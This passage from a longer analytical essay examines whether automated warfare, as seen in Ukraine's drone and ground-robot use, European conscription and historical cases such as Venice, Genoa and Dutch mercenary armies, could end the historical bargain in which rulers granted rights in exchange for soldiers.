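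Major Bradley Craycraft, a US Army strategist, worries about a different loss in Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Giants, Ethical Infants* (2026). Craycraft begins at Agincourt in 1415, where English longbowmen killed large numbers of French knights. A knight took fourteen years to train and the revenue of a manor to equip, so kings turned to cheaper soldiers. They needed ordinary people to fight and gave them rights and a shared national identity in return. Craycraft calls this exchange a "blood-equity contract".

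The dates also don't fit the argument, because the archers' service to their king did not win them the vote. In 1430, fifteen years after Agincourt, Parliament restricted the vote in English county elections to men with freehold land worth at least forty shillings a year.

Craycraft's argument about the present depends little on this history. It draws on Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general and military theorist, who saw war as a combination of the government's policy, the army's skill in the face of chance, and the people's passion. If no soldiers come home in coffins, voters have less reason to care about a war, so a government can keep small wars going indefinitely. Craycraft acknowledges that volunteer armies and long-range strikes had already begun to separate voters from war.

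In this version, people can keep all their rights. They still vote, but they pay less attention to what their government does abroad, and it becomes less responsive to them on that subject. The prediction is narrower than the others and easier to believe, because it doesn't require the fifth premise or much of the fourth. A cheap war could go almost unnoticed, though taxpayers might still object to an expensive one. This version gives no reason to expect the government to neglect schools or pensions.

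### From citizens to companies

The political scientist Severini (2026), in *War by Other Means*, agrees that citizens will lose power but thinks somebody else will gain it. Severini draws on Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, who held that people escape anarchy by authorizing a sovereign to use force on behalf of them all. In Severini's reading, the sovereign's power still depends on the people who supply the force. If the sovereign fails in its duties, they can withdraw their strength by dodging the draft, deserting or mutinying, whereas robots do none of these things.

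But the companies that design, program and maintain the robots can refuse to cooperate, so the government comes to depend on them. Severini expects a new social contract in which states answer to these companies more than to citizens. Severini doubts that a government could solve this by seizing a company, because much of the company's value lies in staff who could leave.

This partly rejects the fourth premise. Governments still face pressure, but it comes from a small number of firms and their owners. In terms of the six conditions, the firms hold something the government needs and can withhold it, though Severini notes that they do not yet coordinate well. Government would still be a bargain, but with a narrow group, like the Prussian state's bargain with the Junkers.

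Hobbes is an odd authority for this argument, because he thought subjects owed a sovereign obedience as long as it could protect them, even if it ruled badly. The argument's most important claim, that rulers behave better when their soldiers might desert, is much closer to Tilly, whom Severini does not mention.

Severini also points out that states will automate at different speeds. Ukraine is short of people, so even an inferior robot may be worth buying if it saves a soldier. Russia can mobilize more men and has less access to advanced electronics, so it has more reason to keep using soldiers. This makes it harder for scarce soldiers to demand more, because those in the best position to bargain live in the countries with the most reason to replace them.

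### One part of a larger loss

In the version of the argument best known among people who work on AI risk, armies are one of several reasons a state needs its people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, without any AI system seizing power. In discussing the state, they cite Tilly's 1990 book and research on rentier states, which live on income from resources such as oil instead of taxing their people. A state needs people to pay taxes, staff its security forces and run its legal system. If AI does all of this, the state has less reason to look after its citizens and can roll back their liberties more easily.

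Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue for the fourth premise, which most writers on weapons assume. People cannot fall back on their position as taxpayers if most of them have no taxable work. The paper also makes the fifth premise less demanding, since nobody has to abolish elections if institutions can slowly stop serving people while keeping their outward form. Citizens might still vote every four years, but the government would no longer have much reason to act on the result.

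Von Knebel ranks the automation of labour, and the inequality that may follow, as the greatest danger, with automated armies and cheaper repression playing "a contributing role". Citing Ticchi and Vindigni, and work by Onorato and colleagues, von Knebel argues that leaders gave people the vote in order to raise large armies. The review concludes that this reason for granting the vote will become obsolete, though the need to tax people for war might continue to give them some protection. The ranking is a judgement based on existing literature, and von Knebel does not measure either effect.

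The review separates the reasons democracies arise from the reasons they last, and one of the reasons they last is military. Democracies have won a large share of their wars. Von Knebel suggests that their soldiers were more loyal and their technology was better, and that automation could remove both advantages. Existing democracies could then decline by losing wars or copying more successful autocracies, even if none of their governments wanted to revoke a right.

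This argument depends on why democracies won. As the review acknowledges, they may have won because they were more careful about which wars they started. If so, automation could remove their advantage by making governments less careful, which is Craycraft's worry, but not by making soldiers' loyalty irrelevant.

*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, another forum essay, discusses military control alongside surveillance and economic production, and calls it the most speculative of the three. It suggests asking how many people must cooperate before a government can use force. A robot army would still need people to maintain and supply it, so the number would not fall to zero. But each job a machine takes over leaves one fewer person who could hinder the government by refusing to cooperate.

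*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that states will lose much of their incentive to serve citizens whose labour has no value. But it expects the people who own capital or run governments and AI companies to keep control, unless the AI systems themselves have the wrong goals. This is an important correction to the claim that humanity as a whole loses influence, but it makes little difference to the concessions claim, which is about what the people in charge give to everybody else.

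According to the same notes, a gradual problem leaves time to respond. Jedlička similarly complains that the scenarios contain plenty of feedback that makes things worse and none that slows the decline, as if people would lose their power without resisting. This counts against the fourth premise. Workers and voters who expect to lose their leverage can use it while they still have it, for example to pass laws about who controls automated forces. Jedlička describes how such opposition might form but gives no evidence that it would succeed. Delay would also do more harm here than with most political problems, since people would have less to bargain with each year they waited.

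### How much of the argument is new

A political scientist could fairly object that most of this is old theory with AI added. Tilly had already linked rights to the need for soldiers, as had Ticchi and Vindigni in their model. Research on rentier states had also shown how a government might neglect people whose work it does not tax. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) explains gradual disempowerment by comparing income from AI to income from oil, and Smith had made much the same comparison in the Quartz article. Writers on AI also often repeat one another. The first person to respond to *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* asked whether its author knew several earlier works on the same theme.

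The comparison with oil cannot settle what AI would do, because researchers disagree about whether there is a political resource curse, the supposed tendency of resource wealth to keep governments undemocratic. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, the political scientists Benjamin Smith and David Waldner (2021) report substantial evidence against such a curse, and results that differ from one region to another. They trace the disagreement to problems of theory, measurement and research design.

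*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* wrongly puts the oil states Saudi Arabia and Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Von Knebel more accurately suggests that elites who no longer need people might still provide basic services to keep their support, as the Gulf monarchies do. If AI income worked like oil income, people could lose their say in government and still live comfortably.

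The objection is right about the separate parts of the argument, but AI might add something new by replacing people in fighting, production and administration at the same time. This matters because a single concession can win several kinds of cooperation. A man who has the vote may be more willing to serve in the army, pay his taxes and work honestly in a government office.

In the earlier invented example, willing soldiers saved the ruler 3 billion compared with forced ones, and the rights they wanted cost him 2 billion. Suppose willing workers, who pay their taxes without much trouble, save him another 5 billion, and willing officials save him 1 billion. The table shows what happens, in billions, when machines take over some of these roles.

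| Roles that machines take over | What willing people still save the ruler | Does he grant rights costing 2? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | Yes |
| Fighting | 6 | Yes |
| Production | 4 | Yes |
| Fighting and production | 1 | No |
| Fighting, production and administration | 0 | No |

With these numbers, the ruler refuses to grant the rights only when machines replace both soldiers and workers. Military automation can therefore determine whether people get rights in one country and make no difference in another, depending on what else the government still needs from its people. The example assumes that people bargain as one group. If only some of them work or pay tax, the ruler could grant rights to those people and ignore the rest.

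Earlier substitutes usually replaced people in one role at a time. A prince who hired foreign soldiers still had to find the money to pay them, and an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and police its streets. No government has yet replaced people in all three roles at once, so there is no direct historical test of the claim that doing so would end the bargain.

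## How many people a war fought with machines still needs

The war in Ukraine is the closest thing yet to a test of the third premise, that machines will replace soldiers. Both armies rely heavily on drones, but after more than four years of fighting, both governments are still struggling to find enough men.

A government that uses machines to reduce the number of people at the front may need more people elsewhere. Those at the front hold positions, attack, carry supplies and bring back the wounded. Others operate and maintain the machines, usually from somewhere a little safer, and engineers and factory workers, most of them civilians, design and build them. Mounting a machine gun on a remotely steered robot takes the gunner out of the trench, but people still have to steer and repair the robot, and a factory has to replace it when the enemy blows it up.

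### Attacks without infantry

In December 2024 the Khartiia Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, without sending any infantry. The brigade's spokesperson, Volodymyr Dehtiarov, announced this on national television, according to the Kyiv Independent's *For first time Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground FPV drones*. The brigade used dozens of machines, including ground robots with machine guns and first-person-view (FPV) drones, which are small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera and crashes into the target.

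*Inside the first ever all-drone assault by Ukraine* (Mak, Matviienko and Lastovyria, 2025) describes the attack as a test of whether several units could coordinate so many machines at once, which at first looked likely to fail. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment* (2024), citing a spokesperson for the brigade, says only that the attack was "reportedly" the first of its kind.

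No infantry advanced, but many people took part in the attack, and the difficulty was getting them to work together. The attack is also weak evidence about whether machines could have held the ground for weeks afterwards. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine conducts the first ever assault done exclusively with drones*, an article on the same brigade, acknowledges that no product could yet replace human soldiers. The available systems still had trouble with reliability, coordination and adapting to real combat.

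Machines now carry out some missions that used to need commandos. In August 2024, soldiers from five Ukrainian units crossed the Black Sea to raid Kinburn Spit, a strip of land under Russian control. When Ukraine attacked it again in July 2026, an uncrewed boat put ashore a ground robot, which fired a machine gun at its targets using an AI-assisted targeting system. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, reports that this was probably the first mission of its kind. But a raid is easier to automate than most of what infantry does, because nobody has to stay and hold the ground.

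Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until July 2026, launched a project called the Army of Robots in September 2026. It aimed to put a humanoid robot into combat within six months and to capture a Russian position without infantry within a year, according to YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026). The second goal suggests that capturing positions without infantry was not yet routine in 2026.

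### Robots as porters and stretcher-bearers

Ground robots mostly carry supplies and people. DELTA, the Ukrainian military's combat-management system, recorded 7,511 robot missions to deliver supplies or evacuate people in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026). Bidochko reports that about 95 percent of robot tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade are of this kind and 2 percent are combat. The brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons in January 2026.

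Many people used to die doing this work. Trucks can bring ammunition, water and food only part of the way to the front. Soldiers then had to move the loads to pickups, to all-terrain vehicles or motorcycles, and finally onto their own backs, in an area where Russian drones were looking for them. The drones also added to the loads that robots now carry, because units that had to scatter and dig in needed more batteries, jamming equipment and building materials.

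Commanders can also accept the loss of robots. One Ukrainian soldier was stuck near Russian positions for 33 days. Russian forces destroyed six of the robots sent to fetch him, and the seventh brought him back alive after a 64-kilometre journey. Six failed attempts by human rescuers might have killed a dozen people.

Robots have begun to do other dangerous jobs too. *Ukraine uses new unspooling ground drones for dangerous frontline wire work* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a six-wheeled robot that lays wire barriers in place of combat engineers. But Bidochko judges that, overall, the ground fleet mainly takes over labour and adds little killing power. It has replaced some of the people who supply the infantry, but far fewer infantry soldiers.

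### Drones and the demand for soldiers

Aerial drones do much of the killing. Fedorov put their share of battlefield strikes at over 95 percent (Thomas 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Ukraine's defence ministry calculated that Ukrainian drones had killed or wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between January and late October 2026 (Rushton 2026, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*). Both figures come from one side in the war. Neither is a share of casualties, since the first counts strikes, which may each wound several people or nobody, and the second includes only casualties caused by drones. Roman Kostenko, secretary of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, put the drones' share of casualties at about 70 percent for both armies in early 2025.

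These numbers show what kills soldiers, but they don't measure how many soldiers an army needs. They may be evidence against the third premise. If the ministry is right, Ukrainian drones took about 30,000 Russians a month out of action, at least for a time, and Russia had to replace most of them to keep its army the same size. A drone can reduce the number of people its own side needs while increasing the number the enemy needs, so when both sides have drones, the two effects work against each other.

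Russia's efforts to find men fit this. President Vladimir Putin set the authorized strength of the armed forces at 1.5 million military personnel in 2024, though the number serving may differ. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Soldiers Are Increasingly Dying Instead of Being Wounded* puts Russian casualties since the invasion above 1.5 million. In August 2026, Ukraine's presidential office said that Russia planned to mobilize 300,000 people that year and 300,000 the next because it had heavy losses and too few volunteers. York (2026), in *Ukraine reveals latest intelligence on Russia's mobilization plans*, adds that Putin had tried hard to avoid another mobilization since the autumn of 2022, when a forced call-up drove hundreds of thousands of Russians to leave the country.

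By November, Yurii Fedorenko, a Ukrainian drone commander, was claiming that mobilized men reached the front within five to seven days. Mukhina (2026), in *Russia now sends mobilized men to front in 5 to 7 days*, also reports his claim that Russia was paying foreigners to fight. Ukrainian officials and officers have good reason to portray Russia as running out of men, so their figures should be treated with some caution. But the call-up of 2022 and the flight that followed are not in doubt. Even an authoritarian government with many drones needed men so badly that it risked public anger to get them, though it also paid volunteers for years to avoid that anger.

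### Why Ukraine is still short of people

Ukraine has about a million people in its armed forces, out of an estimated population of 39 million. Its mobilization rate, the share of the population in the armed forces, is about 2.6 percent. The rate in the United States is below 0.4 percent.

Only a small fraction of the million are at the front, according to *Ukraine grapples with a shortage of troops at the front* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, found that many front-line units had 50 to 60 percent of their intended personnel, and some as few as 30 percent. In some sectors, at most 12 fighters held 5 to 10 kilometres. At that density, 1,500 to 3,000 people could occupy the entire 1,250-kilometre front at any one moment. Other sectors have more fighters, and fighters need relief, but the comparison shows that only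 a small part of a modern army is in the front line.

Ukraine is short of soldiers even though, as Livingstone reports, drones and small crews have replaced infantry in many parts of the line. Without the drones, Ukraine would presumably need far more soldiers to hold the same front, or would have lost more of it.

Replacing soldiers with machines has worked better in defence than in attack. Drones can make it deadly to cross a field, which is most of what a defender wants. An attacker who clears the field still has to send people to occupy it. Commanders and analysts told the Associated Press that Ukraine didn't have enough troops to exploit the advantages its drones had created. A deputy commander near Pokrovsk, in the east, said the battalion barely had enough people to hold its sector. Their accounts are stronger evidence than commanders' usual requests for more soldiers, because these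 commanders had drones and still could not advance.

Ukrainian soldiers have also kept some bargaining power. In early 2026, by Fedorov's count, about 2 million men were evading service and about 200,000 soldiers were absent without permission. In June the ministry offered infantrymen higher pay and fixed terms of service. At the same time, recruiters were stopping men on streets and trains, and deserters faced up to 12 years in prison. The war involves more drones than any before it, but Ukraine still relies on the mixture of force and bargaining that Tilly described.

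The concessions were money and a date for going home, not political rights. They still show that men had something the government needed (condition 2) and that many could refuse to give it (condition 3). More pay for infantry is also the opposite of what one would expect if drones had made them easy to replace.

### The people behind the machines

"Uncrewed" weapons often still have a crew, who work from somewhere else. A photograph published with Mukhina (2026), *War's next tech leap*, shows a Ukrainian machine-gun turret on a ground robot. Its operator uses a tablet, sometimes from a dugout hundreds of metres away. The robot keeps the gun steady and is exposed to danger in the operator's place, but the operator still decides where it goes and when it shoots.

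Software is gradually taking over parts of this job as well, such as targeting on the Kinburn robot. If one person could supervise ten robots instead of steering one, the army would need far fewer operators for the same number of robots. But it might keep the operators and buy ten times as many robots, especially if the enemy was doing so.

Maintenance has become harder. Ground robots near Kupiansk now last only three or four missions, down from 12 to 15, because of FPV drones and mines, a commander in the Khartiia Brigade says in *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots “Persian elephants”* (Mukhina, 2026). If robots along the whole front lasted that briefly, August's 25,143 missions would have used up 6,300 to 8,400 of them, compared with about 2,000 at the older rate.

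Ukraine may receive 50,000 ground robots in 2026, or roughly 4,200 a month, according to Griessel's *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots* (2026). That would be plenty at the older rate of loss but far too few at the Kupiansk rate. Griessel adds that manufacturers build the robots to different standards, which makes them hard to operate in large numbers. An army with many incompatible models needs more training, more spare parts and probably more mechanics.

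People are also needed to make the robots. Machine tools do some of the manufacturing, and AI can help write the software, but people still design the robots, run the factories, and find the motors and batteries. A government can buy robots abroad or hire engineers at home, whereas few countries can hire a million willing infantrymen. Automation therefore shifts some of the government's dependence from soldiers to taxpayers and weapons firms, though how much leverage those groups have is a separate question.

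American spending shows the same shift. In 2008 the United States had 1.5 million people on active duty and a basic defence budget of about $480 billion, or $320,000 per person. By 2024 it had 1.28 million people on active duty and a budget request of $895 billion, or about $700,000 per person. These figures are not adjusted for inflation. They come from Ferguson (2025), *Ghost in the Machine*, which argues that the trend is a mistake.

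### Ferguson's case for large armies

Michael Ferguson, a US Army major and historian, objects to using uncrewed weapons as a reason to have fewer soldiers, though not to the weapons themselves. Ferguson argues that new weapons look decisive in peacetime because nobody has yet fought an equal opponent with them. In a war for survival between technological equals, each side finds countermeasures, the advantage disappears, and both need large reserves of people to defend their ground or attack the enemy's.

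Athens is the oldest of the historical cases. With its fleet, treasury and walls, it could strike other Greek cities at little risk to its own people. Ferguson, following the historian Donald Kagan, argues that years of success with few casualties made the Athenians reluctant to accept a bloodier kind of war when they needed to.

Most of the other cases are American. Between 1945 and 1950, newspapers expected nuclear weapons to bring "push-button warfare", but American infantry then spent three years fighting in Korea. In 1964, Pentagon planners thought bombing would let them control the pace of the war in Vietnam, but the North Vietnamese army soon proved them wrong. In 2002, General Tommy Franks planned a new, high-technology way of fighting in Iraq. Despite hopes that technology would make large occupation forces unnecessary, Iraq and Afghanistan had each required more than 100,000 American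 troops by 2012.

Ferguson also collects forecasts about robots. In 2014 an American general suggested that they could replace a quarter of US troops by 2030. In 2017 a British analyst predicted that the United States would have more combat robots than human soldiers by 2025, which turned out to be wrong.

The argument is mostly about soldiers on the ground, and the people who operate and build machines appear in it chiefly as targets. An enemy who can't reach a drone's owner on the battlefield may attack its operators, mechanics, engineers or factory workers. In July 2024, American and German intelligence agencies foiled a Russian plot to kill Armin Papperger, the head of a German company that supplied weapons to Ukraine.

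The cases are good evidence against trusting forecasts of bloodless war, but weaker evidence about autonomous weapons. A Greek warship had about 170 rowers, so Athens relied on a different group of people, many of them poor, rather than replacing people with machines. Nuclear bombs and aircraft could destroy a great deal but could not search a village or guard a crossroads, so armies still needed infantry. An autonomous weapon that could do those jobs might replace soldiers where the earlier weapons did not.

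More autonomy would weaken the step in Ferguson's argument from technological equality to a need for people. When countermeasures destroy the machines on both sides, the side with larger reserves has the advantage, and Ferguson assumes that these reserves have to be human. An infantryman takes 18 years to raise and months to train. If machines could take and hold ground, and a factory could make thousands of them a month, each side would draw its reserves from factories, and technological equality would lead the two sides to compete in industrial production.

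In Ukraine, machines are good at watching, striking and carrying, but people still do most of the occupying. Ferguson's conclusion therefore fits the present well, particularly for wars in which an army must control inhabited territory. It would become doubtful if robots routinely captured positions and kept them supplied and repaired with little human help. Whether robots will be able to do this is an engineering question that cannot be settled by studying past wars.

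### Conscription returns while the Pentagon plans for robots

Several European governments have recently decided that they need more people:

- **Denmark** extended its draft lottery to women who turn 18 after 1 July 2025, and decided to lengthen service from four months to eleven.
- **Croatia** had suspended compulsory service in 2008. Its parliament voted in October 2025 to bring it back as two months of basic training.
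- **Germany** passed a law in December 2025 under which men born in 2008 or later must answer a questionnaire about their fitness and willingness to serve. Service remains voluntary unless parliament votes otherwise, with pay of about 2,600 euros a month. The government wants 260,000 active soldiers by 2035, up from about 180,000.

These governments still wanted more soldiers after watching more than three years of drone warfare in Ukraine. They might be wrong about the future, or slow to adjust. They are also not rebuilding the mass armies of the twentieth century, since Germany's troop target is about 0.3 percent of its population and Croatia's recruits will go home after two months as a partly trained reserve.

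The laws show little sign of granting new political rights in exchange for military service. Danish women won the vote in 1915, 110 years before they faced the draft. In countries where everyone can already vote, a government that needs soldiers has to offer something else, and Germany is offering volunteers a good wage.

On 30 September 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a memo of 30 November by Owen West and Max Strasiser, the two officials in charge of setting up the command. They want a nominee for commander by 7 January and the command operating by 1 October 2027. Such a command needs authorization from Congress, but they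 wrote that the secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act.

West and Strasiser describe the command's mission as building affordable uncrewed systems in large numbers and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy weapons with cheap ones. The first savings it promises are on equipment. Their timetable also included instructions to the armed services on career fields for robotics, so despite the command's name, the Pentagon still expects to need specialists to run the machines.

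Hegseth named the effort Project Agincourt, after the longbowmen's victory of 1415, which happens to illustrate the same point. The longbow made an archer more dangerous than an armoured knight, but the king still had to find thousands of archers.

Europe and the United States differ partly because of geography. European governments want reserves because they are preparing to defend their own territory against a neighbour with a large army. The United States mostly fights far from home, and its voters are more willing to lose machines than soldiers in those wars. The two trends are compatible, since conscripts can learn to fly drones.

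International rules could also affect how many operators armies need. On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. They left open whether the rules would be binding, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* in The Science Diplomat. A rule that a person must approve every strike would make armies keep more operators, even if the software could strike without them.

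### Fewer soldiers or none

Condition 2 still holds when machines make each soldier more effective, because the ruler still needs something that his people hold, but it no longer holds for soldiers if machines make them unnecessary. Nearly all the machines used in Ukraine so far make soldiers more effective without making them unnecessary. A delivery robot does a porter's work and a drone lets 12 people hold a sector that once needed hundreds, but the 12 still have to be there and the drone still needs a pilot.

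The first kind can still be enough to end a bargain. In the earlier invented example, the consent of 200,000 soldiers saved the ruler 3 billion, so he granted rights that cost him 2 billion. Suppose drones make every soldier twice as effective and cost the same whether or not the soldier is willing.

| Situation | Soldiers needed | Saving per willing soldier | Total saving | Does he grant rights costing 2 billion? |
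|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drones | 200,000 | 15,000 | 3 billion | Yes |
| Drones double each soldier's effectiveness | 100,000 | 15,000 | 1.5 billion | No |
| Drones do the same, but unwilling operators are costlier | 100,000 | 30,000 | 3 billion | Yes |
| Cheap machines do all the soldiers' work | 0 | – | 0 | No |

If a ruler needs half as many soldiers, consent is half as valuable to him, and he refuses to grant rights in return even though he still needs an army. The remaining soldiers could win smaller concessions, such as better pay or a fixed term of service, which is roughly what Ukrainian infantrymen got.

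The result changes if drones make unwilling soldiers more costly. While an unwilling rifleman can shoot into the air, an unwilling drone operator can crash an expensive machine and blame enemy jamming, leaving officers unable to prove otherwise. If a forced operator costs 30,000 more than a willing one, consent is worth as much as it was before drones. The bargaining power soldiers keep therefore depends on both how many jobs remain and how hard those jobs are to supervise.

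## States that hired their armies or received them from abroad

Rulers fought without their own subjects long before drones existed. Some hired foreigners, others received whole armies from a powerful ally, and others fought wars small enough to pay for with customs duties and loans. Tilly himself wrote about the first two cases. All three bear on condition 6, that no other supplier exists, because these rulers had another supplier.

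### Four periods of raising armies

Tilly's 1990 book divides European military history into four periods, with dates that varied from region to region:

- **Patrimonialism**, until the fifteenth century in much of Europe. Rulers called up vassals, tribal levies or city militias, and lived on rents and tribute from land and people they controlled directly.
- **Brokerage**, roughly 1400 to 1700. Contractors recruited mercenaries for the ruler, and independent financiers lent him money and collected many of his taxes.
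- **Nationalization**, roughly 1700 to 1850. States recruited more and more of their soldiers at home, and ran their armies and tax offices themselves.
- **Specialization**, from about 1850. Armies became a separate branch of government, distinct from the police and the tax office. Legislatures gained more control over military spending, and states took on many new tasks, such as paying pensions.

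Rulers granted rights in exchange for soldiers mostly during the period Tilly calls nationalization. For about three centuries before that, in the period he calls brokerage, many European states hired their soldiers, and rulers depended heavily on contractors and lenders. A government that bought machines instead of recruiting its citizens would in some ways be returning to brokerage.

Some states of that period relied on what Tilly called the capital-intensive mode. Their rulers made agreements with capitalists, whose interests they carefully protected, and used the money to hire or buy military force, so they could fight without building a large permanent administration. Russia and Brandenburg, by contrast, extracted men and supplies from a mostly rural population, while France and England combined the two methods.

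### Venice and Genoa

Venice paid for its wars out of trade. It taxed goods passing through the port and made wealthy households lend it money at interest. On land it hired *condottieri*, contractors who supplied companies of soldiers. At sea, free Venetians rowed many of the galleys for a long time, and Venice later added convicts and men from its overseas territories.

The families that lent Venice the money also governed it. From 1297 the Great Council, which chose the republic's officials, admitted hardly anyone from outside a fixed set of families. Around 1500 these families included about 2,500 adult men, in a city of more than 100,000 people. Rowers had no seats on the council, even though many were Venetians and the fleet could not move without them.

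The council did admit new families in emergencies, in return for large contributions. In 1381, after a war with Genoa that nearly destroyed the republic, Venice admitted thirty families that had contributed heavily to the war effort. During the long war for Crete in the seventeenth century, it sold noble status for about 100,000 ducats a family. These were exactly the kind of concessions Tilly describes, and they went to wealthy families.

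In Genoa the lenders had even more power. In 1407 the state's creditors formed the Casa di San Giorgio, which collected the taxes that paid the interest on their loans. It governed Corsica for about a century from 1453. In 1528 Andrea Doria, an admiral and military contractor with his own galleys, left French service to serve the Habsburg emperor, took control of Genoa and backed a constitution that reserved public office for a closed list of families.

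Tilly expected something like this in his 1985 essay, where he argued that "oligarchies of the protected classes" tended to dominate politics afterwards in places such as Venice and Holland, where protecting merchants mattered more than the state's other uses of force. Hiring soldiers reduced the number of people these governments had to bargain with, but did not remove the need to bargain.

The hired soldiers were hard to control. Duck of Minerva criticizes Tilly's account with examples from Italy and Germany, where employers had trouble coordinating with one another and with their mercenaries. A contractor had his own interests, and his employer could rarely watch him closely enough to know whether he was fighting hard. Venice had this problem with the count of Carmagnola, a commander it hired away from Milan to fight Milan. After several slow campaigns, the Venetians suspected him of colluding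 with his old employer, and they beheaded him in 1432.

### The Dutch Republic

The Dutch fought Spain from 1568 to 1648, with one long truce. Germans, English, Scots and French made up a large part of their army, and at times most of it. The Dutch raised most of the money themselves, and Holland, the richest of the seven provinces, paid about 58 percent of the common budget.

In Holland's assembly, eighteen towns had one vote each, and the nobles shared one more. Regents from wealthy families governed the towns and usually chose their own successors. They decided on taxes, held much of the public debt and could refuse to pay for troops. In 1650, two years after the peace with Spain, Holland began dismissing soldiers against the wishes of the commander-in-chief, William II of Orange. William arrested six regents and sent an army against Amsterdam. The city compromised, but he died of smallpox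 that autumn, and Holland governed itself without a prince of Orange for the next 22 years.

A hired army was sometimes a threat to the people who paid it. Most soldiers had no stake in Holland's liberties, and William could order them to march on the province that supplied most of their wages.

Ordinary people in Holland paid some of the highest taxes in Europe but had no vote. Much of the revenue came from duties on goods such as beer, fuel and milled grain, which were hard to withhold because people could avoid them only by going without the goods. In 1748 crowds wrecked the houses of tax farmers, private contractors who paid the state for the right to collect a tax. The province replaced the tax farmers with its own officials, but the rioters gained no say in how much it charged. The republic also gave its residents some protection, because it paid its troops more regularly than most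 states did and they had less reason to loot.

Tests on a larger number of states suggest that commercial wealth influenced which kind of government war favoured. Karaman and Pamuk (2013) compared tax revenues across early modern Europe and found that, under the pressure of war, representative governments raised revenue more effectively in urban, commercial economies, while authoritarian ones did better in rural economies. That fits the Dutch case, since merchants can move or hide their money more easily than peasants can hide land. But a "representative" government in this period could represent only a few thousand men. The result therefore gives holders of capital more reason than other people to expect a voice in an automated state.

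### Men under arms before and after mass politics

The mobilization rates below are percentages of each country's population and come from a table of men under arms in Tilly's 1990 book.

| State | 1700 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 7.1 | 0.8 |
| England and Wales | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| Netherlands | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| France | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Russia | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Tilly warned that the early armies contained many foreign mercenaries, so the percentages overstate how many of a country's own people served. If half the Dutch army was foreign, about 2.7 percent of the Dutch population was under arms, close to Ukraine's rate today. The English figure looks like a wartime peak, since Parliament cut the army in England to 7,000 men after the peace of 1697.

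Even with these corrections, the table contradicts the idea that rights rise and fall with the size of armies. In Sweden, Britain, the Netherlands and France, most people had no vote in 1700, when the rates in western Europe were high, but nearly every adult had one in 1980, when the rates were low. Sweden fits the idea particularly badly, because its kings were absolute rulers at the time of its greatest military effort, and its parliament took power only after Charles XII died in 1718 and the country lost its Baltic empire.

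The table cannot show what people gained by serving in an army of a given size. A government that recruits 5 percent of its population as soldiers through landlords and contractors may need very little consent. People could gain much more from the same level of recruitment if the government had to recruit them directly and they could refuse.

### Armies supplied by a patron

Tilly pointed out that in the twentieth century it became common for one state to lend, give or sell the means of war to another. A poor government could therefore acquire an army without hiring one or raising the money at home. The recipient could neglect its own war effort and still survive, which earlier states could seldom do.

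Many states that gained independence after 1945 acquired their military organization from outside, "without the same internal forging of mutual constraints" that had tied European rulers to their subjects. Tilly expected their armies to overshadow every other organization in the country. If a patron also guaranteed the borders, commanders would face little threat from foreign enemies and could gain a great deal by seizing the government.

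Researchers have tested this prediction, which is about generals as much as rulers, mainly by studying coups and the survival of governments. *The Durability of Client Regimes* (2020), by the political scientist Adam Casey, covers all autocratic client regimes from 1946 to 2010. Support from the United States, France or Britain was not associated with a regime's survival, while Soviet support reduced the risk of collapse. Casey's later book, *Up in Arms*, draws on 280 Cold War autocracies, according to an endorsement published by Hachette Speakers Bureau.

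In a 2024 interview with Democracy Paradox, *Adam Casey on How Military Aid Can Stabilize and Destabilize Foreign Autocrats*, Casey argues that the difference arose because each superpower modeled its clients' armies on its own. The Americans wanted an autonomous, professional army that stayed out of politics, but in a fragile dictatorship this created an organization strong enough to overthrow the ruler. The Soviet Union helped ruling parties control the army, and no army in Casey's data ousted a Soviet-backed regime.

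South Vietnam shows how American aid could weaken the government it was meant to save. American advisers built an army modelled on their own. President Ngo Dinh Diem feared a coup, so he gave important commands to political allies, set up several overlapping intelligence agencies and built a paramilitary force outside the army. The advisers thought these measures irrational because they made the army worse at fighting communists. In November 1960, US-trained paratroopers nearly overthrew Diem, who telephoned the American embassy and did not get the clear support he expected. The paramilitaries held the rebels off until loyal troops arrived. Diem purged more officers, and in 1963 an American-backed coup removed him. About half a dozen regime changes followed over the next few years.

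Tilly's prediction fits the American clients well and the Soviet ones badly. Soviet clients also received their military organization from outside, but their armies did not dominate the state. The patrons may not explain the whole difference, since many Soviet clients were revolutionary parties that already had firm control of their fighters. The population gained no say under either patron, because a durable dictatorship with an obedient, foreign-equipped army can be as unresponsive as a junta.

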